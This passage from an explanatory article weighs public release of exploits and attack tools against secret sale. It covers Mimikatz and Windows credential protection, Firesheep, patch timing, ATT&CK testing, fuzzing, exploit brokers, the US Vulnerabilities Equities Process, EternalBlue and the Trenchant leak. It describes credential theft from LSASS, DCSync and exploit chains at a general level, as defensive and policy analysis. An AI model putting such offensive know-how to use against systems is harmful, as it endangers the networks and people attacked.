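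Detection could also make the link between public exploits and attacks look stronger than it is. Sensors find an attack by matching it against a pattern, and a pattern is easier to write with a public exploit to study. Attacks that use private code may therefore go unrecorded. Part of the apparent effect of publication would then come from better detection rather than more attacks. Jacobs and colleagues mention a related gap in the 2019 study, which is that the companies that write these patterns rarely make a separate one for each common web flaw, so attacks on those flaws don't show up in the data as attacks on a particular vulnerability.

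Attack records can mistakenly count the publication of an exploit as its use. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes this error in a collection that combined several public databases. Of 5,620 records that supposedly marked the first exploitation of a flaw, 2,225 were entries from Exploit-DB, because the software gathering them had treated each published exploit as an observed attack. Correcting the error reduced the number of flaws that attackers had apparently used before disclosure from 458 to 86. Any study that used the uncorrected records to test whether publication leads to attacks would have found a strong link, because many of the recorded attacks were only publications.

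In the corrected records, evidence of attacks appeared a median of 298 days after disclosure, and the first recorded proof of concept appeared a median of 610 days after. This suggests many attackers did not wait for public code, though the two medians cover different sets of flaws, and the data miss any exploit that someone first posted elsewhere.

A better test would need publication to vary independently of how attractive the flaw is. For example, if a framework delayed a randomly chosen half of its new modules by a month, the difference in attacks between the two groups of flaws during that month would measure what the modules contributed. The trial would be cheap, but contributors who believe early release protects people would have to agree to wait, and attackers could still find the same exploits elsewhere.

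### Who uses the public tools

Frameworks and post-intrusion tools such as Mimikatz don't depend on a single flaw, so counts of attacks per vulnerability are a poor measure of their use. In 2020 Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, collected 129 open-source offensive tools, searched malware samples and public reports on intrusions for traces of them, and mapped which hacking groups had used which tools.

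The users ranged from minor criminals to state-sponsored groups. The most widely adopted projects were small libraries that hide malicious code in another running program's memory. Empire, PowerSploit and Quasar were the most common tools for controlling a compromised machine, and Mimikatz was by far the most common for moving from one machine to the next. These findings supported Thompson's claim, made in the 2019 dispute, that real intruders use the public tools.

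Litvak also found that attackers rarely used projects that needed a deep understanding to operate, however powerful, and he suggested that tool authors could discourage misuse by making their tools more complicated. Open-source programs for stealing saved passwords were unpopular too, which he attributed to criminals already being able to buy better ones from each other. This finding is especially useful because it concerns what attackers had without the public tools, and it indicates that a public release added little where the criminal market already offered something good.

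His method finds only tools that leave recognisable traces in incidents that somebody investigated and wrote up, so it would miss a group that heavily rewrote a public tool or was never caught. Intezer's business was identifying reused code in malware, so it benefited from showing how common reuse was. Adoption also does not prove dependence, since a group may use Mimikatz for convenience and have an alternative ready.

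More recent counts have the same problem. Elastic, which sells security software, reported in its 2024 *Global Threat Report* that offensive security tools accounted for about 54% of the malware alerts on its customers' systems, with Cobalt Strike alone at about 27%. An alert does not show whether a criminal or a hired red team set it off. Well-known tools are also easier to detect, so they make up a larger share of alerts than of attacks. The figure does support the narrower claim that a defender who cannot recognise the common public tools will miss much hostile activity.

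### What attackers save and what they hide

A public exploit saves the attacker the work of writing one, and how much work that is depends on the attacker's skill. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) describes a rare private collection of more than 200 zero-days and their exploits, obtained by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. The specialists who developed the exploits needed a median of 22 days to produce a fully working one after finding a usable flaw. A criminal who could not have written the exploit at all gains a capability they did not have, which was Schneier's objection to easy-to-use exploits.

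A tool saves attackers more work than a single exploit does, because it comes with updates, documentation and other people's bug fixes. A criminal group that builds its own program for controlling machines has to maintain it each time Windows changes, while a group that adopts a public project shares that work with the professionals who depend on it. This saving, which daniel-infosec stressed in 2019, is probably greatest for moderately skilled groups, which can operate a complicated tool but would struggle to keep a private one working.

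Attackers also gain anonymity. Investigators often identify a group by its habits, and a program that only one group possesses is among the strongest clues. When a state-backed intruder runs the same Mimikatz as thousands of security testers and petty criminals, investigators can't identify the intruder from the tool and have to rely on other evidence, such as the servers used or the choice of victims. This gives even very capable groups a reason to use public tools they don't need, so finding a public tool in a state operation does not show that the operation depended on it. A public tool can also do harm without making any attack more powerful, because it makes the attacker harder to identify and punish.

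### What attackers would have had anyway

How much attackers gain from a public exploit depends on what they could have done without it. If the maker has already released a patch, skilled attackers can work out the exploit from it, so publication mostly saves them time and lets unskilled attackers exploit the flaw too. If nobody else knows about the flaw, publication could give attackers something they would not have had for years. Which situation is more common depends on how often different people independently find the same flaw.

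In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla argued against looking for flaws at all, and his argument depends on how likely attackers are to find the same flaws independently. When a researcher finds a flaw and the maker announces a fix, attackers learn about it too, and everyone who is slow to patch is in danger. The benefit is that attackers can no longer find the flaw themselves and use it in secret, but this benefit is large only if they were likely to find it. If a program contains a great many flaws and people find them more or less at random, an attacker is unlikely to have found the same one, and publishing it may do more harm than good.

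Rescorla could not measure that chance directly, so he checked whether the rate of new discoveries fell as programs aged. It should fall if a program has few flaws, because finding and fixing them uses up the supply. He found no strong evidence of a fall. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter later studied the operating system OpenBSD and did find one. Bilge and Dumitras cite Ozment and Schechter's work as evidence that disclosure improves security, and note that Rescorla had used a more limited data set. Neither result is conclusive, since discoveries can also fall because researchers lose interest in old software, or stay level because more people have started looking.

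Two 2017 studies estimated very different rates of rediscovery. Using its private collection of flaws, RAND estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% in a year. On average, 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly from the public records of projects such as Chrome, Firefox and Android. It estimated that 15 to 20% of the flaws were found independently by at least two people within a year. For Android alone, the figure reached 20% within 90 days.

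Much of the gap comes from who was looking for flaws and whether they reported them. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports to popular projects, which many researchers examine at the same time, often with similar fuzzers and in the hope of a reward. Those projects also record a duplicate as soon as it arrives. The flaws RAND studied were held by people who kept them secret for use in attacks and would have had no interest in a flaw that anyone could find with a standard fuzzer. RAND could also count a rediscovery only when the second finder made it public, so it would have missed a flaw that another government or criminal group found and kept secret.

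The two rates therefore describe different groups of flaws, and neither measures the chance that a hostile finder would have come across a particular flaw, which is what matters in the debate over disclosure. The 5.7% figure probably underestimates that chance, because it doesn't count people who find flaws and keep them secret. The 15 to 20% figure may be too high for flaws that take unusual skill to find and too low for easy ones. Herr and colleagues thought the true rate was higher for some types of software.

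The low rate of rediscovery also weakens the argument, common on Bugtraq in the 1990s, that attackers already know about any flaw a researcher finds. But it also means that a government or company that keeps a flaw secret for its own attacks runs less risk that somebody else will use the flaw against its country's citizens. RAND's researchers similarly concluded that disclosing a single flaw may give only modest protection.

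Both estimates date from before AI models could find zero-days. If many people now run the same few models over the same code, they are likely to find many of the same mistakes, and the rediscovery rate should rise. Public projects would probably notice this first, through more duplicate reports. A higher rate would make it more dangerous to leave a known flaw unpatched. It would also reduce what an attacker gains when any one flaw is published, since somebody else would soon have found it.

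## How do defenders turn attack tools into protection?

Anyone who runs a computer network can test it by attacking it with the tools that criminals use. Defenders use published attack code to check their own systems, find flaws before attackers do, write rules that detect attacks, train staff, and press software makers to change weak designs.

### Testing one's own machines

An administrator who reads a security advisory first has to work out whether it applies to their systems. Vulnerability scanners often rely on the version number a program reports, which can be misleading. Some Linux suppliers repair an old version of a program without changing its main version number, so a patched server looks vulnerable. Other flaws depend on how the program was built or configured. The Exim flaw of May 2026, for example, affected only copies built with one encryption library.

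A proof of concept is a more direct test. If Heron's administrator runs the published script against a test copy of the server and the harmless file appears, the server is vulnerable. Running the script again after installing the patch shows whether the patch worked. Many Metasploit modules also have a "check" command that looks for the flaw without breaking in.

A failed exploit proves less than a successful one, because the script may not suit that machine and a better one might work. Exploits can also crash the machine under test, so hospitals and factories have good reason not to run them on equipment in use.

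Published code also helps administrators who never run it. A large organisation usually has more known flaws than it can fix at once, so it has to choose which to patch first. Jacobs and colleagues found that attackers use flaws with published exploits far more often than others. This correlation helps administrators decide what to patch, whether or not publication caused the attacks.

### Mimikatz and the redesign of Windows

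When someone logs in to Windows, a process called LSASS (Local Security Authority Subsystem Service) keeps their credentials in memory so that they can open shared files and use other services without retyping the password. In older versions, these credentials included the password itself, a hash (a scrambled form of the password that Windows accepts in its place), and Kerberos tickets, which are temporary passes to services on the network. An intruder with administrator rights on one machine could read all of these. If an administrator of the whole network had logged in there, the intruder could take over the network.

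Benjamin Delpy wrote Mimikatz in 2007 to demonstrate this weakness, according to CIS's *Mimikatz*, a guide from the non-profit Center for Internet Security. He reported one part of the problem to Microsoft in 2011. A login feature called WDigest kept an encrypted password in memory along with the key to decrypt it. Microsoft dismissed his report because an attacker would already need control of the machine, according to CIO's *What is Mimikatz?*. Delpy released the tool to prove that Microsoft had to change how Windows handled credentials.

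Attackers soon used Mimikatz. In 2011, intruders used it to steal administrator credentials from DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to verify websites. DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy within a month, according to CISA's *Publicly Available Tools Seen in Cyber Incidents Worldwide*, a joint alert by the cybersecurity authorities of five countries. In 2017, the destructive program NotPetya used Mimikatz with other tools to extract administrator credentials and spread through company networks.

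Microsoft changed Windows in stages over more than ten years.

| Year | What changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Windows 8.1 stopped storing readable passwords for WDigest by default | Older versions still stored them |
| 2014 | An update brought much of the new protection to Windows 7, Windows 8 and the matching servers | WDigest stayed on unless an administrator turned it off |
| 2015 | Windows 10 introduced Credential Guard, which isolates hashes and tickets | Administrators had to turn it on |
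| 2022 | Windows 11 version 22H2 turned Credential Guard on by default on eligible devices | The Pro edition did not support it |
| 2024 | Windows 11 version 24H2 turned on protection of the LSASS process by default on all devices | Attackers could still steal passwords in other ways, such as recording keystrokes |

Microsoft released the 2014 update on 13 May, according to its *Update to Improve Credentials Protection and Management* (2014). Among other changes, the update made Windows reliably clear credentials from memory after a user logged off and let administrators use Remote Desktop without sending their password to the remote machine. In Microsoft's *An Overview of KB2871997* (2014), the engineer Joe Bialek explained that WDigest could not work without the password, and the company did not want to break systems that depended on it. Windows also had to keep hashes and tickets in memory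 so that users would not have to log in to each service separately. Bialek warned that removing readable passwords reduced the risk but would not necessarily stop attackers.

Credential Guard uses the processor's virtualisation features to keep the hashes and tickets in an area separate from the rest of Windows, where even a program with administrator rights cannot read them. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft is hoping to make it tougher to steal Windows passwords*, conflicts with device drivers led many organisations to leave it off. In February 2022 Microsoft therefore announced that it would turn on a simpler rule by default in Defender, its security software, to stop other programs from opening the LSASS process. Delpy considered this a major step forward, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft is making it harder to steal Windows passwords from memory* (2022).

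It is unclear how much of this Mimikatz caused. Microsoft did have it in mind. Microsoft's *KB2871997 and Wdigest* describes the 2014 update as closing most of the places from which Mimikatz and a similar program, wce, took readable passwords. But attackers could also use wce, and security specialists had known since the 1990s that a stolen hash could stand in for a password. Microsoft also acted only after intruders had begun using Mimikatz, so we cannot separate the effect of publication from the effect of the attacks. If the attacks persuaded Microsoft, some of the benefit depended on harm to the victims.

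### Firesheep and encrypted websites

Supporters of public tools often cite Firesheep, which Eric Butler released at a hacker convention in San Diego in October 2010. At the time, many websites encrypted only the login page. Afterwards they recognised the user by a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser sent unencrypted with every request. On an open wireless network, anyone nearby could copy the cookie and use the account. Firesheep, an add-on for the Firefox browser, automated this by listing the accounts it had captured and letting its user click on one to enter it. Butler wanted to embarrass website operators into encrypting everything.

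In 2007, Robert Graham demonstrated the attack that Firesheep later used, with two programs called Ferret and Hamster, but most large sites carried on as before. After Firesheep came out, Facebook offered full encryption as an option in January 2011, and Twitter did so in March. The timing suggests that an easy tool prompted changes that the harder ones had not, perhaps because journalists and members of Congress could see it work.

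Encryption also spread for other reasons. Google had encrypted Gmail by default in January 2010, nine months before Firesheep. Facebook's announcement came just after reports that Tunisia's internet providers were stealing users' passwords during the uprising, and Facebook did not finish making encryption the default until 2013. The rest of the web took longer. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that has issued free website certificates since 2015, reported that the share of page loads that were encrypted rose from about 58% in June 2017 to 81% in February 2020. By then Edward Snowden had revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, and Google's Chrome browser had begun to label unencrypted sites "not secure". Firesheep probably led some large sites to adopt encryption months or a few years early, but it explains little of the later growth.

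### Do makers patch sooner when a flaw is public?

Mimikatz and Firesheep are single cases, and supporters may remember them because they ended well. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang, looked for a general pattern. It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, to measure how long vendors took to release a patch before and after a flaw became public.

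The study found that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment, if it had not already done so. For example, if a maker has a 1% chance each day of releasing a patch while a flaw is secret, the patch takes 100 days on average. If publication raises the daily chance to 2.5%, the average falls to 40 days. The study also found that makers acted faster on severe flaws, that open-source projects patched faster than companies selling closed software, and that makers responded more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC had disclosed the flaw. A second set of data gave consistent results.

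Gene Spafford asked for this kind of evidence on Bugtraq in 1994, and it supports the people who told him that publication put pressure on software makers. It doesn't settle his other worry, that makers in a hurry test their patches less. The flaws that became public early also weren't chosen at random, so they may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not observe.

Vendors have since become faster at fixing flaws under Project Zero's 90-day deadline. Ryan Schoen of Google reported in 2022 that they took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws Project Zero had reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Schoen had no comparison group without a deadline, so other changes in the industry may account for some of the improvement.

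### Rules that recognise an attack

When a maker is slow to fix a design, defenders have to detect attacks that exploit it. The simplest detection rule looks for distinctive features of the tool itself, such as text in its file. CISA and its partners found that most up-to-date antivirus programs recognise unmodified Mimikatz, but that attackers can sometimes evade them by changing the code slightly or running it only in memory. One espionage group used a modified version called Wrapikatz, according to MITRE's *Mimikatz* (2017).

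Detection rules last longer when they look for what an attack must do. For example, Mimikatz can steal passwords from a domain controller, the server that holds an organisation's credentials. Organisations often have several domain controllers that copy data from each other. In an attack called DCSync, Mimikatz imitates one of them and requests password data from another. CIS advises defenders to list the addresses of their real domain controllers and raise an alarm when such a request comes from any other address. An attacker can rewrite every line of Mimikatz without escaping this rule, because the attack consists of sending that request. Defenders could write the rule because they could see from Mimikatz exactly what the request looked like.

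Many attackers don't modify public tools. CISA and its partners reported in an alert that a British energy company discovered an intruder in February 2018 because PowerShell Empire was contacting its operator with default settings. An intruder with a private tool might have stayed hidden. The alert also says that a Mimikatz alarm almost certainly means that a person is active in the network, so even an easily evaded detection rule is worth having.

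A detection rule for Mimikatz misses attackers who steal credentials some other way. Microsoft's *Detecting and preventing LSASS credential dumping attacks* (2022) lists the methods the company saw most often between March and August 2022. Besides Mimikatz, attackers used legitimate Microsoft programs that can save a copy of a process's memory, including Windows' built-in Task Manager. Defenders who watch for any unusual program opening LSASS can catch many of these methods.

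### From known techniques to repeatable tests

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques intruders use. It started the catalogue in 2013 and made it public in 2015. ATT&CK groups techniques by the attacker's goal, such as stealing credentials or moving to another machine, and numbers each one. Reading the memory of LSASS, for example, is T1003.001. The entry for Mimikatz links the tool to 17 techniques and sub-techniques and names more than 50 hacking groups that have used it. A defender can go through the list and ask which of these techniques the organisation would detect.

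Defenders can test their alarms with Atomic Red Team, a free library that the security company Red Canary released in 2017. Each test is a short set of commands that carries out one ATT&CK technique, usually with further commands to undo the changes. A test for T1003.001, for example, might save a copy of LSASS's memory on a spare machine. If this triggers no alarm, the defender writes or corrects a detection rule and runs the test again. Defenders can repeat the tests after every software update without hiring a red team.

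MITRE's free tool, Caldera, runs attack techniques in sequence. The defender installs a small program on the test machines and chooses a profile, which is a list of techniques that a particular type of intruder uses. Caldera then uses the results of one step in the next, for example by trying a stolen password on a second machine. Besides testing individual alarms, as an atomic test does, a Caldera exercise can show whether staff recognize that several weak signals belong to one attack.

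In May 2022 the testing organisation AV-Comparatives tested Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint against 15 ways of stealing credentials from LSASS. Some of the tests came from Metasploit and Empire, and the testers had modified Mimikatz so that antivirus programs would not recognise it. In the first run Defender prevented 11 attacks and detected three of the other four. AV-Comparatives gave Microsoft its logs, Microsoft improved the product, and Defender prevented the remaining four in a second run. Microsoft says all its customers received the improvements.

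The repeat test used attacks that Microsoft had already studied, so it does not show how Defender would handle new ones. A test that Microsoft ran itself may be a better guide to that. Microsoft turned on the rule that stops programs from opening LSASS, which had been off in the main test, and that rule alone blocked all 15 attacks. This one general restriction did as well as a set of improvements aimed at particular methods. Microsoft is reporting on its own product in both cases, although AV-Comparatives also published its results.

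There is less evidence that full red-team exercises improve detection. In 2022 a CISA red team entered the network of a large critical infrastructure organisation with mature defences and moved between its sites. Staff did not detect the team, even when it tried to provoke a response. CISA used the case to recommend regular testing for every organisation, however advanced its security. The exercise showed that detection had failed. To measure improvement, CISA would have to repeat the exercise later and compare the result with similar organisations that had not had one. Organisations have little reason to publish such results, because doing so would reveal their weaknesses.

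### Finding flaws before attackers do

Fuzzing began when Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was working over a dial-up connection during a storm and stray characters on the line made programs crash. He and his students then fed random characters to common Unix programs, and reported in 1990 that this could crash or hang between a quarter and a third of them.

Modern fuzzers are less random. They start with a valid input, such as an ordinary email address for Heron, and make small changes to it. The fuzzer records which parts of the program run each time. If an input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. Memory mistakes don't always cause a crash, so a second tool, called a sanitizer, stops the program as soon as it accesses memory it should not. Someone who knows the code must also write a fuzz target, a short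 program that passes the inputs to the part under test.

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016 to fuzz open-source projects continuously and for free. Five months later it was running 10 trillion test inputs a day on 47 projects and had found more than 1,000 bugs, including 264 potential vulnerabilities, according to Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017), in *OSS-Fuzz*. By August 2023 its reports had led to fixes for more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 bugs in about 1,000 projects, according to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms. *OSS-Fuzz Delivers Continuous Fuzzing for 1,000+ OSS Projects* gives the latest detailed totals, from May 2025, as over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs.

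These totals do not measure attacks prevented. Attackers use only a small share of published vulnerabilities, and many of the flaws fuzzers find would probably never have interested them. The timing of the discoveries matters more. In a 2021 study of 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs, Zhen Yu Ding and Claire Le Goues found that OSS-Fuzz often caught bugs quickly and developers often fixed them quickly. If a fuzzer catches a mistake before the next release, users never receive the flawed version and have nothing to patch. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, add that defenders have deeper access than attackers to the systems they test, a point they also apply to AI.

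Fuzzers find bugs only in the code that their fuzz targets run. In 2024 Google used a language model to write more targets, which helped to find 26 vulnerabilities. One was about two decades old and was in OpenSSL, the encryption library behind most secure websites, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*. In spring 2026 a research project repaired some broken fuzz targets and found another OpenSSL flaw that had gone unnoticed for 25 years, according to FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign*. Fuzzing also does little to find weaknesses like WDigest, which worked as Microsoft had designed it, without crashing.

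Open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers, also have to fix the bugs that fuzzers find. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) acknowledges that finding more vulnerabilities gives these maintainers more work, and that poor AI-written submissions overwhelm many of them. Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has sent some reports with a patch written by CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind. OSS-Fuzz tests each patch and does not send patches to projects that restrict AI-written code. For now, Google's engineers also review each patch first. The patches fix only memory errors in C and C++ programs.

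### Who has the skill to use them

People learn this work by using the tools. In an essay for Privacy International, Eireann Leverett argues that free tools let people outside wealthy organisations learn about security, and says that many of his students began encrypting their email after he showed them how to forge it. Employers also look for attack skills when hiring. The OSCP, a widely recognised qualification, requires candidates to break into a set of machines in a day-long exam, and much of the preparation uses public exploits.

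The tools help most in organisations that already employ people with the skills to use them. Microsoft advised customers to search their server logs for programs that still used WDigest before turning it off, but a small organisation may have nobody who knows how to do this. In one case that CIS describes, an intruder entered a local government's network through a supplier, stole passwords with Mimikatz and copied files from shared drives. The government noticed antivirus and network-scanning alerts but had to ask specialists from MS-ISAC to investigate. CIS runs MS-ISAC to help state and local governments, and has charged for membership since June 2025.

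Money also affects who is protected. Credential Guard requires an Enterprise or Education licence, according to Microsoft's *Credential Guard overview*, so businesses that run the cheaper Pro edition don't get it. The LSASS protection introduced with Windows 11 version 24H2 covers every device and needs no decision from the owner, as Microsoft's *Advanced credential protection* explains. It arrived 13 years after Delpy reported the WDigest problem, and computers running older versions of Windows still don't have it on by default.

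## What happens when attack capabilities are sold in secret instead?

The researcher who finds the flaw in Heron could sell it to someone who will keep it secret instead of disclosing it. Heron's maker then doesn't learn of the flaw and writes no patch. Defenders have no proof of concept to test with and no exploit to study when they write detection rules. Fewer attackers have the exploit, but that advantage lasts only as long as the buyers and sellers keep the secret, and several have failed to.

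### Who sells and who buys

The sellers are independent researchers and small specialist companies. Some sell directly to a government customer they know. Others go through a broker, a company that buys exploits and resells them. Zerodium, Operation Zero in Russia, and Crowdfense are brokers that have advertised openly. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* describes Crowdfense as a high-end broker in the United Arab Emirates with institutional clients.

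*Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) describes zero-days as a strategic resource in the competition between the United States and China. DeSombre Bernsen told the Lawfare podcast that a researcher who sells through a broker may not know who will use the flaw, especially when brokers sell to each other. The buyer may not know who else has the exploit, because a broker can sell it twice.

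Phone exploits fetch the highest prices because breaking into a phone usually takes several flaws, used together in an exploit chain. The first might let an attacker run code in the browser, the second get out of the restricted area where the browser runs, and a third take control of the operating system. A zero-click chain works without any action by the victim, while a one-click chain needs the victim to open a link.

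Spyware companies buy or develop exploit chains, add a program that copies messages or switches on the microphone, and sell the complete service to police forces and intelligence agencies. The best known are Israel's NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, and Intellexa, which makes Predator. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts*, a study of the trade's intermediaries, says that many states buy on the open market partly because they lack the staff to build these capabilities themselves. An earlier study by the same think tank, in 2024, mapped 435 organisations and people in 42 countries, including 49 spyware vendors and their investors, suppliers and subsidiaries. It found that vendors often changed their names and moved between countries.

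### What the advertised prices mean

Brokers' top offers have risen steeply. Zerodium raised its offer for a remote iPhone exploit from $1 million to $1.5 million in September 2016, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers offered up to $500,000 for WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram zero-day exploits*. In September 2019 it offered up to $2.5 million for a zero-click Android chain and $2 million for an iPhone one (Paganini, 2019). Crowdfense offered $3 million in 2019 for a zero-click exploit on either system. Its 2024 programme had a budget of $30 million and paid between $10,000 and $9 million per submission, according to Security Affairs.

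Operation Zero offered even more, from $200,000 to $20 million for iPhone and Android exploits (Paganini, 2023, *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*). In March 2025 it also sought exploits for the messaging app Telegram, offering up to $4 million for a full chain.

These are advertised prices, and the maximum applies only to rare exploits that meet strict conditions. In August 2017, Zerodium offered its $1.5 million only for zero-click attacks. Crowdfense evaluates only fully working exploits, according to SecurityWeek. CPO Magazine suggests that Operation Zero may never have meant to pay anything near $20 million. 9to5Mac notes that war and sanctions may have inflated Russian prices, since many people will not or cannot deal with a Russian company. However, Sergey Zelenyuk, who runs Operation Zero, said that Zerodium and Crowdfense probably paid more than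 their lists showed.

Actual sales rarely become public. Internal files that a hacker published in 2015 showed that the Italian spyware company Hacking Team had bought an exploit for Adobe Flash, a browser add-on, for $45,000 in 2013. A thief who sold eight exploit components to Operation Zero received up to $4 million in total, according to a US prosecutor. Neither sale was for a complete chain of exploits for a phone, so the two sales do not disprove the advertised maximum prices, but they suggest what more ordinary products sell for.

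Exploit prices reflect how hard a product is to attack more than how much harm an attack would do. When Android overtook the iPhone on Zerodium's list, CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) gave improved Android security as a possible reason. TrendAI found that Crowdfense paid much less for flaws in edge devices, the firewalls and similar equipment that connect an organisation to the internet. Yet edge devices and other security appliances accounted for just over half of the zero-day exploitation that Google attributed to state espionage groups in 2025.

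### Why a buyer leaves the flaw unpatched

An exploit loses most of its value when the software's maker releases a patch, so buyers are also paying for the flaw to stay unknown to the maker. Software companies that reward researchers for reporting flaws have usually paid less. Apple's reward programme paid at most $2 million when Crowdfense was offering up to $9 million. Paying in instalments, as Hacking Team did, also gives the seller a reason to keep quiet after the sale.

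Governments face a further difficulty because the flaw that lets an intelligence agency into a foreign ministry is also present in hospitals at home. The United States weighs intelligence gathering against domestic security through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from 2010. The White House published the current rules in November 2017. An agency that obtains a flaw unknown to the maker submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA) and recommends that the government either disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat has one working day to notify the other agencies, which have five to respond.

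If the agencies cannot agree, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members come from the intelligence, military and law enforcement agencies and from departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Energy. They consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, whether users would install a patch, and what intelligence the government would lose. After a decision to disclose a flaw, the agency should normally tell the product's maker within seven working days. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider the decision every year.

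The rules exempt some flaws that the government obtains under agreements with private or foreign partners, which can include flaws it buys. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to unlock the iPhone of a gunman who had attacked an office party in San Bernardino, California. It then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had bought the use of the method but not the technical details. A government report released in 2025 gave the first official count of disclosed flaws, 39 in 2023, but did not include the number the government kept secret.

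The likelihood of rediscovery is the hardest factor for the board to judge. RAND's low estimate would favour keeping many flaws secret, but it is an average, and an agency cannot know which flaw somebody else is about to find. Google's *0-days exploited by commercial surveillance vendor in Egypt* describes a Chrome flaw that a researcher reported independently, and that Google believes Intellexa was already using against targets in Egypt. Google patched it on 5 September 2023. The researcher's report ended the flaw's secrecy without a leak and protected people the researcher knew nothing about.

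### EternalBlue

EternalBlue, a Windows exploit developed by the NSA, is the best-documented case of a secret capability that leaked. It attacked SMB version 1, an old protocol Windows computers use to share files and printers. A specially made message caused Windows to write data outside the memory reserved for it, which let the attacker run code with full control of the machine. The attack needed no password or action by the user, so a program containing EternalBlue could spread between computers by itself.

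Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years. They said it had produced a great deal of intelligence, and that some officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft. The agency kept the flaw secret until it learned that someone had obtained its tools. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had begun publishing and auctioning NSA material in August 2016.

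| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch for supported versions of Windows | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya begins to spread | 105 |

WannaCry encrypted the files on each computer it reached and demanded payment to restore them. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days and disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts in England. Microsoft released a patch even for Windows XP and other versions it no longer supported. The British researcher Marcus Hutchins slowed the outbreak by registering a web address he had found in the code. WannaCry stopped running if it got a response from that address. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea.

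NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its victims had no practical way to recover their files. It entered through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and then spread inside company networks. It infected unpatched machines using EternalBlue and a second leaked NSA exploit, and reached patched ones using passwords it stole with code based on Mimikatz. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion, and Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence.

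Publication did cause the harm from the two worms, as supporters of secrecy can point out, since the attacks began only after the Shadow Brokers had given the exploit to everyone. But the long period of secrecy made publication more dangerous. If the NSA had told Microsoft five years earlier, users would have had years instead of two months to install the patch, and Windows XP would have received it routinely, because Microsoft supported that version until April 2014. The NSA would have lost the intelligence it gathered with the exploit. Outsiders cannot weigh that loss, because the agency has not published what it learned.

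The NSA's tools may also have spread before the leak. Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group linked to China had used a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA program for controlling a compromised machine, since at least March 2016. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tool from traces of an NSA attack. If so, other groups can copy an agency's tools after it uses them, without stealing its files.

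### The Trenchant case

Trenchant, part of the American defence company L3Harris, develops exploits for the US government and its allies. Its former general manager, Peter Williams, is an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). On 29 October 2025 Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets. Over three years he had taken eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker, which Uren identifies as Operation Zero.

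The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026) describes written contracts that provided for an initial payment and further payments for technical support. In February 2026, the judge sentenced Williams, the former general manager, and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, watches and jewellery. His employer lost $35 million.

The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and Zelenyuk the same day. According to Hansen of the news site MeriTalk, the Treasury said the company had sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user and withheld vulnerabilities from software makers. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the State Department also used a law on the theft of American intellectual property for the first time. The sanctions can make payment harder but cannot recover the exploits.

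Trenchant had restricted its products far more tightly than companies that license attack tools to testers, but the person who broke those restrictions ran the business and had an intelligence background. His buyer then had good reason to resell the tools. Prosecutors said the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices, but they did not identify anyone the buyers had attacked.

### From spies to criminals

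Williams sold individual components, whereas Coruna, a kit for attacking iPhones, passed between attackers as a complete product. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes 23 exploits in five full chains, which covered iPhones running iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google saw three kinds of attacker use the kit in a single year.

In February 2025, a customer of a surveillance company used part of an iPhone hacking kit in a highly targeted operation. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group placed the same code on hacked Ukrainian websites and delivered it only to selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put the whole kit on a large number of fake financial websites. The sites attacked any vulnerable iPhone that loaded them, wherever it was, and searched it for bank details and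 the recovery phrases that open cryptocurrency wallets.

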